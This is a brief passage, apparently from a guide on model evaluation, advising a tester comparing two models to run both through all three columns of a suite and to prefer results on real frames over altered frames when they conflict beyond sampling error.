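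A tester choosing between two models should run both through all three columns. A suite that misestimates the size of the loss can still rank the models correctly. If one model does better on the altered frames but the other does better on the real frames by more than the sampling error, the tester should choose based on the real frames.
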